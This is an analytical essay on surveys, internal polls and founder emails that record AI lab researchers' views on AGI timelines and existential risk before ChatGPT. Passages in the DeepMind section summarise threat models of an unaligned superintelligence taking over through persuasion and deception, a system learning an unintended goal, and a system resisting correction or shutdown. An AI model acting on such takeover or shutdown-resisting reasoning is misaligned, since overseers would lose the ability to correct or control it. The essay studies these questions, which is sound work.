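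Nineteen respondents named one of those organisations and described themselves as technical or strategy researchers. Eleven (58 per cent) gave answers above 10 per cent, including 10 of the 15 technical researchers. Bensinger reported that he had been wrong. He thought opinion in the field had probably shifted since 2017, but that he should have hedged more when he repeated the claim.

He missed by less than it appears from those figures, because five of the nineteen answered exactly 10 per cent. If he had predicted that 80 per cent of researchers would say "at least 10 per cent" instead of "more than 10 per cent", he would have been right, since 16 of the 19 did. The total also depends on MIRI, where all five respondents answered more than 10 per cent. Elsewhere 6 of 14 did, including 2 of the 5 technical safety researchers who named OpenAI as their affiliation.

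All of these fractions describe people who replied. To see what they imply about everyone who received the survey, let *q* be the unknown share of non-respondents who would have answered above 10 per cent. If 38 per cent of recipients replied and 58 per cent of those were above the line, then:

share of all recipients above 10 per cent = (0.38 × 0.58) + (0.62 × *q*)

The first term is 0.22. If every non-respondent would have answered 10 per cent or less, *q* is 0 and the share is 22 per cent. If all of them would have answered above 10 per cent, *q* is 1 and the share is 84 per cent. Based on the survey alone, the share could be anywhere between those two figures.

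This calculation assumes that researchers at the named organisations replied at the same rate as recipients in general. Nobody can check this because Bensinger did not publish how many of those researchers received the survey. If only 30 per cent of those who received it replied, the range would widen to between 17 and 87 per cent.

The original prediction is still just within the range, but for it to be true, about 93 per cent of the non-respondents would have had to hold estimates above 10 per cent. A reader who finds that implausible can narrow the range by assuming something about the non-respondents, though the narrower limits would come from that assumption and not from the survey. If between 40 and 75 per cent of the non-respondents were above 10 per cent, for example, the share of all recipients would be between 47 and 69 per cent.

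The uncertainty is at least as great for OpenAI alone. Suppose 15 technical safety researchers there received the survey and only the five who named OpenAI replied. Two of those five answered above 10 per cent, so the number of the 15 who held that view could be anywhere from 2 to 12.

### Reasons to distrust the averages

Bensinger pointed out that respondents who had followed the online argument might have anchored on a figure they had just read and adjusted too little from it. Respondents also knew he was running the survey, and might have wanted to please him because he was known to think the risk was high. He removed respondents' names before releasing the spreadsheet, so at least some of them had given him their names.

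Social pressure can also push estimates down. One participant in a similar survey in 2020 recalled feeling uneasy about answering 65 per cent when they expected many respected colleagues to say 10. They worried about making themselves or their community look strange. A safety researcher at OpenAI could have had both motives, and the survey responses can't show which was stronger.

Surveys of this kind also have trouble reaching sceptics. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and got replies from about a tenth of them, and acknowledged that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Some sceptics refuse on principle. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined a post-2021 survey of conference authors because of its framing.

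Most of the selection in Bensinger's survey happened before he sent any invitations, because he wrote to people who had chosen to work on AI risk. Their views can differ widely from those of the rest of the profession. Field asked respondents how far they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, on a scale from 1 to 5. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 and people in industry 3.57. That survey included only about ten safety researchers and came after ChatGPT, but it suggests that treating a lab's safety team as a sample of its staff could be quite misleading.

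Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research and had commented on Bensinger's draft questions, called the results "ridiculously non-robust". He asked readers not to cite the survey as evidence that "experts predict 30% chance of doom from AI". Bensinger himself was later less careful, writing that 91 per cent of researchers on long-term AI topics at a list of organisations, including DeepMind, had given misalignment a double-digit probability. That is true of the people who answered, 40 out of 44. Among all 117 recipients the share could have been as low as 34 per cent, and no one can say whether any of the 40 worked at DeepMind.

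The written comments are also unrepresentative of the group. Bensinger noticed that people with high estimates were more likely to explain their answers, so an article quoting the most interesting comments would make the respondents seem more alarmed than they were.

### War and misuse

Bensinger did not ask about misuse, but Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett had done so in August 2020. They sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021).

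The 2020 survey was sent to research institutes, think tanks, Open Philanthropy and some independent researchers. None of the five labs was among the organisations listed. The independent researchers could have included someone with a lab connection, but when Bensinger compared the two surveys, he counted OpenAI and DeepMind as groups that only he had approached. The 2020 results therefore describe people whom lab safety teams read and argued with, not the teams themselves.

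Respondents had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause:

- a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of taking over the world;
- many AI systems learn during training to seek influence, and humans lose control once the systems are capable enough;
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future;
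- developments in AI lead to a war between humans, or make one far worse;
- someone deliberately misuses AI, other than in such a war.

The median probability for each scenario was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, while "other scenarios" received 20 per cent. The median respondent gave the first three, which all involve misaligned AI, a combined probability of 50 per cent. Most individuals, however, thought some scenarios much more likely than others. For every scenario, at least one person put the probability at 70 per cent or more, and almost everyone considered at least one scenario unlikely. Respondents also rated their certainty on a scale from 0 (random guesses) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die), and the median answer was 2.

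The blogger Scott Alexander, who saw the unpublished full results, noted a slight difference by profession in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. People in government and policy gave more weight to war and misuse than people in technical work, who gave more weight to misalignment. As far as Alexander could tell from the graphs, the gap was roughly the difference between 10 and 15 per cent. Lab safety teams consisted largely of technical researchers, so they may also have given more weight to misalignment, though this is a guess based on a small difference among other people. The results also don't show how much respondents feared concentrated power in particular, because respondents gave one number for all kinds of misuse, which Alexander took to include a permanent dictatorship, a permanent oligarchy of billionaires, and terrorists with new weapons.

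The two surveys are hard to reconcile on the overall level of risk. In the 2020 survey, the median estimate for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, from any of these causes, was 10 per cent and the mean was 23 per cent. Nine months later, the median estimate among Bensinger's respondents was 30 per cent for misalignment alone. The narrower category of disaster received the higher estimate, as it did in the 2022 conference survey.

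This is partly explained by who responded. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who stated an affiliation in 2021, compared with 1 of 43 in 2020. But removing both the MIRI staff and everyone who gave no affiliation lowers the 2021 median for misalignment only to 26 per cent.

The answer format probably affected the results too. Bensinger let people type any number, whereas the 2020 respondents chose from a list that began at 0.0001 per cent and had fourteen options below 10 per cent but only two above 90. People given such a list may assume that small numbers are normal. The gap between OpenAI's median of 26 per cent and the 2020 median of 10 per cent therefore doesn't show that the lab's safety researchers were more worried than their colleagues at think tanks and universities.

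Respondents may have interpreted the question differently. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett meant their definition to include disasters that better decisions about AI could have prevented, such as a nuclear war that a safe AGI would have stopped if anyone had built one in time. They conceded in the discussion under the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* that the instructions had not made this clear.

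In *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*, Clarke warned that such misunderstandings can go unnoticed, so that organisers average the answers as if everyone had understood the question the same way. Clarke also said that strictly screening out people who know little about a scenario tends to select those who are more worried about it, because people who have thought about it longest are likely to take it most seriously. Clarke suggested that interviewing a substantial fraction of a small population might take less time than perfecting a questionnaire, and that an interviewer could find out what each person meant by a number.

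## Polls taken inside OpenAI and DeepMind

OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive. Their vote is the only known poll from before 2023 that included a lab's ordinary staff. In August 2022, eight safety researchers at DeepMind rated 43 arguments that AGI would destroy humanity. Their ratings partly fill a gap in Bensinger's survey, in which no respondent said they worked at DeepMind.

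### The yearly vote at OpenAI

Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World*, reported a vote at OpenAI in which half the lab considered AGI likely within 15 years, or by about 2035. Employees gave widely differing estimates and mostly treated the vote as a fun way to bond. Hao wrote the article for MIT Technology Review after three days at OpenAI's office, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020).

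Hao described the vote in only three sentences and did not report the number of voters, the definition of AGI, the distribution of answers or the exact question. OpenAI itself does not appear to have published any of the results, although a yearly vote should have produced several sets.

Without the poll's question, it is unclear what kind of answer "likely within 15 years" summarises. Perhaps each employee named a year, and half the years fell before 2035. Some may have named the year by which they gave AGI an even chance, and others the single year they thought most probable. The two years can be far apart. Someone who thinks AGI might take a century, but will probably come soon if it comes at all, could name 2032 as the most probable year and still put the chance of AGI by 2035 below 50 per cent.

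Or perhaps employees were thinking in probabilities, and half of them put the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50 per cent. In that case the average probability across the lab has limits:

lowest average = (0.5 × 50) + (0.5 × 0) = 25 per cent

highest average = (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 50) = 75 per cent

The combined forecast in the 2016 conference survey implies roughly a 20 per cent chance of HLMI by 2035, if the probability rose steadily between its figures for 2025 and 2061. The lowest average consistent with the OpenAI vote is only slightly higher, at 25 per cent. But the average could be that low only if half the employees of a company that aimed to build AGI thought it impossible within 15 years, so the true figure was very probably well above 25 per cent.

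The middle answer at OpenAI was that AGI was about 15 years away. In the 2019 conference survey, the 27 repeat respondents who gave dates put HLMI 40 years away. HLMI is a stricter standard than AGI as OpenAI's Charter defined it, which could explain part of the difference. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the new respondents in 2019 considered a standard much closer to the Charter's, and their combined forecast was still 2060. OpenAI's staff seem to have expected AGI sooner than the rest of the field, perhaps by two decades.

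If Hao's figure is even roughly right, the half of OpenAI's staff who took early AGI seriously must have included many people who were neither founders nor members of the safety team, since the founders were by then a small fraction of the staff. The staff did not agree that AGI was close, because the other half expected it to take more than 15 years or gave no such forecast.

Both conclusions depend on turnout. Hao wrote of "half the lab" but could easily have meant half of those who voted. If 60 per cent of employees voted and half of them chose a date within 15 years, the share of all employees with that opinion could be from 30 to 70 per cent, depending on what the others thought. People who enjoyed speculating about AGI may also have been more likely to vote.

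A vote that people treat as a bonding exercise is less reliable than a careful forecast. An employee might name an early date out of enthusiasm, or a late one to seem level-headed. If colleagues could see each other's answers, some may have moved towards the majority. But nobody was answering for the benefit of the press or investors, so the vote is more believable than a public statement.

The result is also too old to show what OpenAI's staff believed just before ChatGPT's release. Hao reported it before the company released GPT-3, before Anthropic's founders left, and before many of the 2022 staff joined. Later votes might have shown whether GPT-3 changed people's minds, but no results are public.

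### Forty-three arguments at DeepMind

In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published a list of 43 arguments for expecting AGI to kill everyone. Members of DeepMind's alignment team discussed the list to work out which arguments worried them most and how their own research should change. Eight of them then rated every argument, in an exercise run by Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind research scientist who posts under the username Vika. *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022) collects the ratings, published on 12 August, and other posts by the team.

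Krakovna estimated that the equivalent of 20 to 25 full-time staff worked on alignment at DeepMind, so the eight were roughly a third of that group and less than 1 per cent of the company's employees. They said they did not speak for DeepMind or its other safety researchers, and it is not known how they differed from the colleagues who did not take part.

The team summarized each argument in a sentence or two, usually copied from the parts Yudkowsky put in bold. Members rated the arguments "agree", "mostly agree", "unclear", "mostly disagree" or "disagree", and could add comments. Everyone had read the full list at some point, but when rating an argument, some looked at Yudkowsky's text and others only at the summary.

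The team published the eight ratings of each argument without names, sorted from agreement to disagreement. This protected individuals, but it also means readers cannot track one person's answers across arguments. For example, if three people thought the labs could cooperate and three thought AGI would be easy to contain, readers cannot tell whether they were the same three.

The team listed nine arguments as having the most agreement, four as having the most disagreement and sixteen as the most controversial among its members. The other fourteen were in none of these groups.

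#### Could an unaligned superintelligence take over?

Yudkowsky argued that a sufficiently intelligent system could gain overwhelming power with only a modest connection to the world, such as the ability to exchange messages with people. It could persuade or deceive people into doing what it could not do itself, and use their help to build capabilities that no longer depended on human infrastructure.

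This was one of the nine arguments with the most agreement. One member thought a system that could only produce text could probably take over if it advised many people who tended to defer to it and nobody was being careful, but doubted it would happen the way Yudkowsky imagined. Another agreed but said that much depended on the words "sufficiently high" in the description of the system's powers.

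The argument concerns only what an unaligned superintelligence could do if one existed, so a person could agree with it completely and still think that nobody will build one. The team agreed almost as readily that AI would not stop at the human level of ability. One member called this "possibly a major source of disagreement" with the wider machine-learning community, and so presumably did not expect ordinary researchers to answer as the safety team had.

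#### Does training give a system the intended goal?

Developers train a neural network by adjusting it until it scores well on some measure. Yudkowsky argued that even a perfect measure does not produce a system that *wants* to score well on it. For example, if developers reward a program for reaching a coin that is always at the right-hand end of a video game level, the program may learn to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Both behaviors earn the same score as long as the coin stays there.

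The team broadly agreed with this too. The one member who commented was unsure about the strong form of the claim, because training on a measure usually pushes a system some way in the intended direction. That member still strongly agreed that developers do not get the right goal automatically. The team also broadly agreed that there is no reliable test of whether an AI system's output is "aligned", so developers cannot simply train on the results of one.

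Members were nearly unanimous about the danger but disagreed about whether research could avert it. Yudkowsky had also argued that no one knows how to give a system a particular goal or check that the system has it. Of the five members who commented, three agreed or mostly agreed. Two mostly disagreed because they thought interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, might provide a way to check.

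#### Must a small group take drastic action?

Making one AGI safe would not stop a more careless developer from building a dangerous one a year later. Yudkowsky concluded that the makers of the first aligned AGI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", an intervention powerful enough to prevent anyone else from building an unaligned one.

The DeepMind team put this among the four arguments it disagreed with most. Its members thought the period of acute danger had to end somehow, but rejected the idea that a few people would end it with one sudden move. Of the five who commented, two disagreed, two were unclear, and one mostly agreed but thought an ordinary strategy on a human timescale would probably be enough. Krakovna later said trying to stop everyone else by deploying an AGI would itself be quite dangerous.

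One member thought an AGI would be more useful for explaining the risks of misalignment, designing better regulation or improving alignment research. The same member reversed Yudkowsky's picture, thinking that the tiny group would be the people who wanted to build a tremendously ambitious and dangerous AGI, and that most of the world would support making do with more limited systems instead.

That comment came from someone whose employer had been trying to build AGI since 2010. It was also the closest the exercise came to addressing who should control AI. The list was about AI systems escaping human control, and the team did not rate any arguments about terrorists, dictators or companies using an obedient AGI for their own ends.

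#### Could the labs agree not to build it?

Yudkowsky argued against cooperation on the grounds that computer chips are everywhere and knowledge of how to use them keeps spreading. He thought a lab that held back would only delay AGI until others caught up, so the world could not simply decide not to build it.

This argument split the team. Of the four members who commented, three were unclear and one mostly disagreed. None of them thought an agreement would be easy. One considered worldwide cooperation very difficult but thought cooperation between Western labs was feasible and could buy time, or perhaps even be enough to get through the dangerous period. This person thought it might work especially well if timelines were short, presumably because fewer competitors would have time to catch up. Another said that extreme circumstances sometimes produce extreme political changes.

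The team took the possibility seriously enough to include cooperation in its list of possible work. It suggested controls on computing power, norms about what researchers should publish, and demonstrations of misaligned behaviour that might persuade people of the danger. Safety researchers at DeepMind were openly discussing coordinated limits on AGI months before ChatGPT was released. They could make recommendations about the company's projects, but Krakovna acknowledged that they had no power to stop them.

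### What agreement meant

The team's main criticism of its own exercise was that it used a single rating to cover two questions. People often agreed with an argument as Yudkowsky had stated it but disagreed about how much it increased the risk from AGI, and many of them gave a rating near the middle of the scale. The team concluded that it should have collected separate scores for whether the statement was true and what it implied.

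On "corrigibility", the ratings alone would make some team members seem closer to Yudkowsky than they were. A corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off. Yudkowsky argued that this goes against the nature of any system that chooses its actions by their results, because it cannot achieve those results once people switch it off. The team listed this among the arguments with the most agreement. But one member thought developers could avoid building systems that pursue results so single-mindedly, and another explicitly rejected what they took to be Yudkowsky's view, that every AI system tends to become like that.

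The same thing happened with Yudkowsky's argument about interpretability. He wrote that discovering that an AI system was planning to kill people would not show anyone how to build a stronger system that wasn't planning to. All four members who commented mostly agreed, but one added that such a discovery would "massively" change the situation because it would transform the debate among labs and governments.

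Team members may not have been rating the same claims. Krakovna later described the team's discussions of the "sharp left turn", a scenario proposed by Nate Soares of MIRI in which an AI system's abilities suddenly leap ahead, the methods that had kept it aligned stop working, and people cannot intervene in time. Krakovna found the original account vague, and colleagues seemed to interpret it in different ways when they discussed it. The eight team members may also have interpreted some of the 43 briefly stated arguments differently, so some of their agreement may be accidental.

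The exercise also did not produce a probability of disaster. Krakovna gave a rough one separately, when she corrected an outsider's overview of alignment research that sorted groups by how hard they thought the problem was. She placed DeepMind's alignment team in the "fairly hard" category, which corresponded to a 10 to 50 per cent chance of doom. Five of the six people who named OpenAI in Bensinger's survey had put the risk from misalignment in the same range. This is slight evidence that safety researchers at the two labs had similar views, but the range is wide and the DeepMind estimate relies on one person's impression of her colleagues.

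The ratings also did not cover timelines. The most closely related argument they covered was that AI would gain abilities quickly once it became intelligent enough, which the team found controversial. One member expected that after roughly human-level AI, AI development and the wider world would "probably get very crazy very fast", while another doubted that fast gains were likely. Neither comment included a date for human-level AI.

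Yudkowsky had complained that nobody else seemed able to write such a list. A member of the DeepMind team answered that they could have written the arguments they agreed with, and often had, which suggests that the team had held some of these opinions for a while. But the ratings were a response to an unusually pessimistic document, and people who spend weeks arguing over such a text may come to define their own position by how far it differs from the author's.

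### The search for a consensus

The team then took a different approach. On 1 November 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, eight people including Krakovna and Rohin Shah published their conclusions about threat models, which are accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe. They had sorted other researchers' threat models by the technical cause of the disaster and by the path from there to existential catastrophe. Then they looked for a threat model that everyone in their group found plausible.

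They did settle on one account. They also concluded that alignment researchers might agree more than their public disputes suggested, because many of the proposed accounts, including their own, contained similar arguments.

The researchers signed the November consensus, so readers know whose opinions it contains, but they don't know whose opinions the August ratings contain. Researchers could all have found the November account plausible while disagreeing about how likely it was. One who gave it a 3 per cent chance and another who gave it 60 could both have accepted it. Writing a joint statement also encourages people to leave out whatever they can't agree on, whereas the ratings showed their disagreements. The November consensus is good evidence that these researchers regarded existential catastrophe from misaligned AI as a real possibility, but poor evidence of how worried each of them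 was.

### One question for everyone, or many for a few

OpenAI's vote could include engineers who had never written about AGI, a group almost absent from the rest of the evidence, but participants gave only a date. DeepMind's exercise showed the reasoning behind people's opinions, including cases in which two people gave the same answer for different reasons. However, it covered only researchers who had already chosen to work on the problem.

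The two results cannot be combined to describe the views of either lab. The half of OpenAI's staff who expected AGI within 15 years may not have accepted the arguments that DeepMind's safety researchers did, and those researchers may not have shared OpenAI's timelines. Finding out whether the people who expected AGI soon were also the most afraid of it would have required asking the same people about both.

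Conjecture, an AI safety start-up in London, surveyed its own staff in April 2023 and published the wording of its questions, the number of answers to each, and the problems it saw in them (Conjecture, 2023). The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 80 per cent, or 70 per cent if only a loss of control counted. Most respondents gave a median date for AGI of either 2030 or 2035, but the company warned that they had probably anchored on a public forecast of 2031 that they could see while answering. The survey took place after ChatGPT's release and Conjecture was not one of the five labs, so the results are no guide to earlier opinion at those labs. The published details do show how much a small organisation can report about a simple poll.

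| | OpenAI | DeepMind | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | by February 2020 | August 2022 | April 2023 |
| Who could answer | all employees | alignment team | all employees |
| Number who answered | not public | 8 | 23, of whom 18 gave a date for AGI |
| Subject | date of AGI | 43 arguments about danger | date of AGI and two questions on extinction |
| Exact wording | not public | public | public |
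| Form of the results | one fraction | all ratings, with comments | medians, averages and ranges |

Even Conjecture did not publish a table pairing each person's predicted date with their risk estimate, so readers cannot tell whether the two were related.

Krakovna hoped other research groups would also rate Yudkowsky's arguments, and shared a blank copy of the spreadsheet for them to use. A few people asked for it, but she later wrote that no other group seemed to have done the survey, so there are no ratings from OpenAI's or Anthropic's safety researchers to compare with DeepMind's.

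## Private emails at OpenAI on timelines and danger

Unlike OpenAI's yearly vote, which produced only a fraction, its founders' emails contain plenty of reasons, along with dates, plans and a few probabilities. The emails all date from years before ChatGPT, but they come mostly from four founders, and outsiders can read them only because one of the four, Musk, fell out with the others.

### How the emails became public

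In early 2024 Musk sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court, accusing it of betraying its mission by building up a for-profit business and no longer sharing much of its research (Anchorage Daily News, *Musk wanted control over OpenAI, emails released by the company allege*, 2024). OpenAI (2024) responded on 5 March by publishing a few old emails. Musk later sued in federal court, where many more messages entered the case file, and OpenAI published a longer selection of its own on 13 December 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* puts the messages from both sources in date order and marks which ones OpenAI released.

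Musk's lawyers also obtained Brockman's private journal. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026, and the court released exhibits over the following days. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) listed and summarised them.

On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had missed the deadline for suing, and the judge adopted that finding and dismissed the claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The jurors answered only questions about the time limit, according to The Decoder (2026), and no court ruled on what the founders had believed. Musk said he would appeal.

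Even a ruling on the merits might have revealed little about the founders' views on AGI. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, explained that the case was about whether the founders' communications had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had violated it, and whether the two men had unjustly enriched themselves.

### Evidence chosen by opponents

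Musk and OpenAI both picked messages to win an argument about money and corporate structure. Musk's lawyers used notes of a September 2017 call to quote him as wanting OpenAI to stay "essentially" philanthropic. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed more of the notes, in which he was discussing how to turn the non-profit into some kind of company. In the same passage, Sutskever suggested defining the mission as "to minimize ex risk [existential risk] by building friendly AGI". That remark is good evidence of how he saw the project, but OpenAI published it while arguing about something else.

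OpenAI released emails in which its founders forecast that AGI would require expensive computers, because it needed to show that a non-profit could not have raised enough money. It would have had less reason to include any emails in which they doubted that more hardware would be enough.

The emails also had gaps before any lawyer became involved. In December 2018 Altman offered to tell Musk about OpenAI's fundraising and its "evolving hardware thoughts", but preferred not to put either in an email. The founders also sent many of their longest emails to Musk, who was then a major donor, so they had a financial reason to sound confident.

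The archive contains almost nothing from ordinary researchers. Musk congratulated eight of the first staff by email on launch day, but the archive contains no replies. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher, appears at length only after leaving for Tesla. The safety team's opinions appear only in one sentence by Altman. Fortune (2025) reported that twelve former employees, most of whom had worked on safety or policy, asked to submit arguments to the court in April 2025, but they were commenting on a later dispute. The archive has one message from DeepMind's Hassabis and nothing from staff at Google Brain, Facebook AI Research or Anthropic.

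### Ideas or computers

In February 2016 Musk told Sutskever, Brockman and Altman that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" was rising every year. He thought it would probably pass 10 per cent within two to three years but might not pass 50 per cent. Musk did not define "a deep mind" but presumably meant something close to AGI. He added that overestimating competitors was far better than underestimating them, so he may have deliberately chosen a high number.

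Musk had suggested that researchers mainly needed to work out how machines could form concepts. Sutskever replied the same morning with other unsolved problems, including learning without labelled examples, applying knowledge from one task to another, and learning throughout a system's lifetime. He thought AI was also "doing pretty badly with language". He wrote that nobody could build human-level AI yet because key ideas were missing, and that computers might also be too slow, though no one could tell. He considered large clusters of computers worth having but less important than talented people.

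By the summer of 2017 he saw computers as far more important. In a June update that OpenAI released, he attributed 95 per cent of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. Researchers had recently learned to combine hundreds of processors in one experiment. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 was using more than a thousand processor cores in each experiment, even for a simplified version with one player on each side.

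On 12 July Sutskever set out the full argument in an email with the subject "The business of building AGI". He claimed that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. He argued that researchers lose track of what they were testing if an experiment takes longer, and use a bigger model if it takes less time, so the speed of the available hardware limits what they can discover. He compared slow computers to a particle accelerator too small to reveal how the universe works.

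He still believed that key ideas were missing, and gave a list much like the one from 2016. He had become more confident that researchers would find them, because he thought history showed that the right algorithms follow once hardware is fast enough. This was the weakest step in the argument. Neural networks needed faster computers before they worked well, but that does not mean every remaining problem will be solved the same way.

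### Ten times faster every year

The forecast depended on hardware for neural networks becoming ten times faster every year for the next four to five years. Neural networks can do many calculations at once, and Sutskever expected the speedup to come from chips that companies were designing to take advantage of that, rather than from smaller transistors or higher clock speeds.

At ten times a year, hardware would be 10,000 times faster after four years. A 12-hour overnight experiment would then do as much computing as the 2017 equipment could do in almost 14 years:

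12 hours × 10⁴ = 120,000 hours ≈ 13.7 years

If speed had instead doubled every two years, roughly the pace people associate with Moore's law, the same night would have equaled only 48 hours of 2017 computing. If it had tripled every year, the night would have equaled about 40 days. At either slower rate, the argument for AGI within a few years would have been much weaker unless OpenAI bought far more machines.

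Sutskever asked to increase OpenAI's cluster from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and expected spending to grow exponentially after that. He thought AGI would ultimately require less than $10 billion of hardware.

Given that growth, he wrote that in "as little as four years" there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI" after an overnight experiment, provided researchers had the right algorithm. He expected them to find it within two to four more years of experimenting. The earliest period he had in mind was therefore about 2023 to 2025, although the four-year figure alone would suggest 2021. He gave no probability for AGI in that period.

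That was decades earlier than the combined forecast in the 2016 conference survey, and a decade or more earlier than the date from OpenAI's later staff vote. But Sutskever was estimating how soon AGI *could* come, not when it would become likely, so he may have disagreed with his colleagues less than those dates suggest.

### How his forecasts turned out

The same email contained four predictions for the next three years, through July 2020. Sutskever's updates that summer also included targets for OpenAI's own projects.

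| Forecast from June or July 2017 | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's program masters one-against-one Dota 2 | July 2017 | beat the world's best players on 11 August 2017 |
| OpenAI completely solves adversarial examples | end of August 2017 | missed |
| A physical robot hand solves a Rubik's Cube | September 2017 | missed; still planning the public demonstration in December 2018 |
| Robotics is "completely solved" | July 2020 | missed, and still not achieved in December 2026 |
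| AI proves a long-unproven theorem | July 2020 | missed; achieved years later |
| AI consistently wins programming contests | July 2020 | missed; achieved years later |
| Convincing chatbots exist, though none passes the Turing test | July 2020 | arguably met by GPT-3, clearly met by ChatGPT in November 2022 |

The robotics forecasts were the worst. In Brockman's notes from 6 November 2017, published by OpenAI, the robot hand was still a future achievement that might transform fundraising. Thirteen months later, Altman told Musk that Rubik's Cube demonstrations would come in early 2019 and that the team would then try mounting two hands on two arms. Handling a cube is also a tiny part of robotics. Adversarial examples, inputs deliberately altered to fool a neural network, were still a problem for researchers long after August 2017.

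AI systems only began winning leading programming contests and settling mathematical questions that had been open for decades around 2025, roughly five years after Sutskever's deadline. Computers had been helping prove old conjectures since the 1970s by checking huge numbers of cases, so he presumably meant a system that could find a proof on its own.

The chatbot forecast is harder to score because "convincing" is vague. In December 2018, almost halfway to the deadline, Altman was still hoping that OpenAI could produce "a good dialogue bot" the following year. GPT-3 came out in mid-2020 and could hold a passable conversation, though OpenAI had not designed it as a chatbot. Sutskever's forecast was right on time if GPT-3 counts, but a little over two years too early if the chatbot had to be a product that ordinary people found convincing.

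Sutskever's deadlines were too optimistic. But the 2016 survey's estimate of about 2059 for AI that routinely proves publishable theorems, a harder task than proving one old theorem, already looks much too late. In mathematics, at least, believing Sutskever in 2017 would have prepared someone better for 2026 than believing the survey.

His forecast for AGI cannot be scored in the same way, because an "actual chance" might have meant 5 per cent or 40 per cent, and the failure of AGI to arrive by 2025 would count only slightly against the lower figure. The hardware assumption can be compared with a later draft announcement from March 2019, in which OpenAI expected to need many billions of dollars in the coming years for large-scale computing, supercomputers and staff. OpenAI was evidently relying on buying more computing power as well as on chips becoming faster.

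### Dota and the staff

Brockman sent Musk a similar forecast on 31 January 2018. He wrote that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI "can really happen" within ten years. This was part of a report on fundraising, so it is partly about what investors would accept. He also claimed only that AGI was possible by 2028, not that it was likely. Brockman wanted OpenAI to have 900 employees by the end of 2020, far more than it had even two years later.

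Karpathy gave Musk his opinion the same day. He strongly suspected that computing power was necessary for AGI and thought it might be sufficient. He argued that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s, and that any new one could be copied almost as soon as someone published it. By then he was competing with OpenAI for Musk's attention, and he concluded that OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla. But he had no obvious need to exaggerate the importance of computing power, and his reasoning was close to Sutskever's.

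*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an update that Zilis sent Musk in April 2018 after speaking with Altman. The Dota program was by then learning the full game, with five players on each side, and she wrote that its sudden improvement was "apparently causing people internally to worry" that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. Her remark is the only known comment in these emails about the timelines of OpenAI's wider staff.

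This is third-hand evidence, because Zilis was reporting what Altman had said about other people. She did not say how many there were, what jobs they held, or what their old and new dates were. Still, they "worried" about shorter timelines, which suggests that at least some staff connected early AGI with danger. Her account also suggests that experience with their own systems shortened their timelines, while the conference surveys' combined date for HLMI hardly changed.

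The founders did not always treat AGI as a practical possibility. In September 2017, during a dispute with Musk and Altman over control of the company, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had "not been seriously considering the implications of success" because it seemed so hubristic. They had let the prospect of financial returns in two or three years guide their decisions. They compared this to the attitude of AI experts who dismiss safety because they "don't really believe that they'll build AGI". Ten weeks earlier, Sutskever had written of waking up to AGI. He may have sincerely expected AGI to be possible within several years without having thought through what would happen next.

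Altman also allowed for the possibility that OpenAI would not build AGI. In August 2018 he told Musk that he would probably take no shares in the company, but might want some if it ended up building something else of value instead. He attached terms for investors that, according to The Verge, included a warning that it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. The warning was unusual, but it helped to explain why OpenAI promised investors so little.

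### If nobody can stop it

The first surviving email about the project, which Altman sent to Musk on 25 May 2015, concerned danger more than opportunity. Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he preferred that someone other than Google do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, and suggested that the technology belong to the world through a non-profit. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduced the message from the court file.

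Even if Altman was right that nobody could stop AI, a new lab would make the world safer only if it was more careful than Google and did not provoke Google into hurrying. Altman did not discuss the second condition in his email. In June he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and described a future letter about the limits the world needed to place on AI. He wanted to release the letter only after the lab was under way.

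In October 2015 Altman suggested a "Safety Board" that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, with himself and Musk as its first two members. By 20 November the plan was for the non-profit's bylaws to require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity", and for researchers' employment contracts to refer to the rule.

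The plan shows that the founders thought their own research might become dangerous on that scale. It does not prove that the rule was ever written into the bylaws or contracts. The check would also have been less independent than the two-key image implies, since Altman, Musk and Sutskever were to sit on the board and two outsiders were to join by majority vote. The board's permission would have been required only for release, which would be too late if an AI system could escape human control during training.

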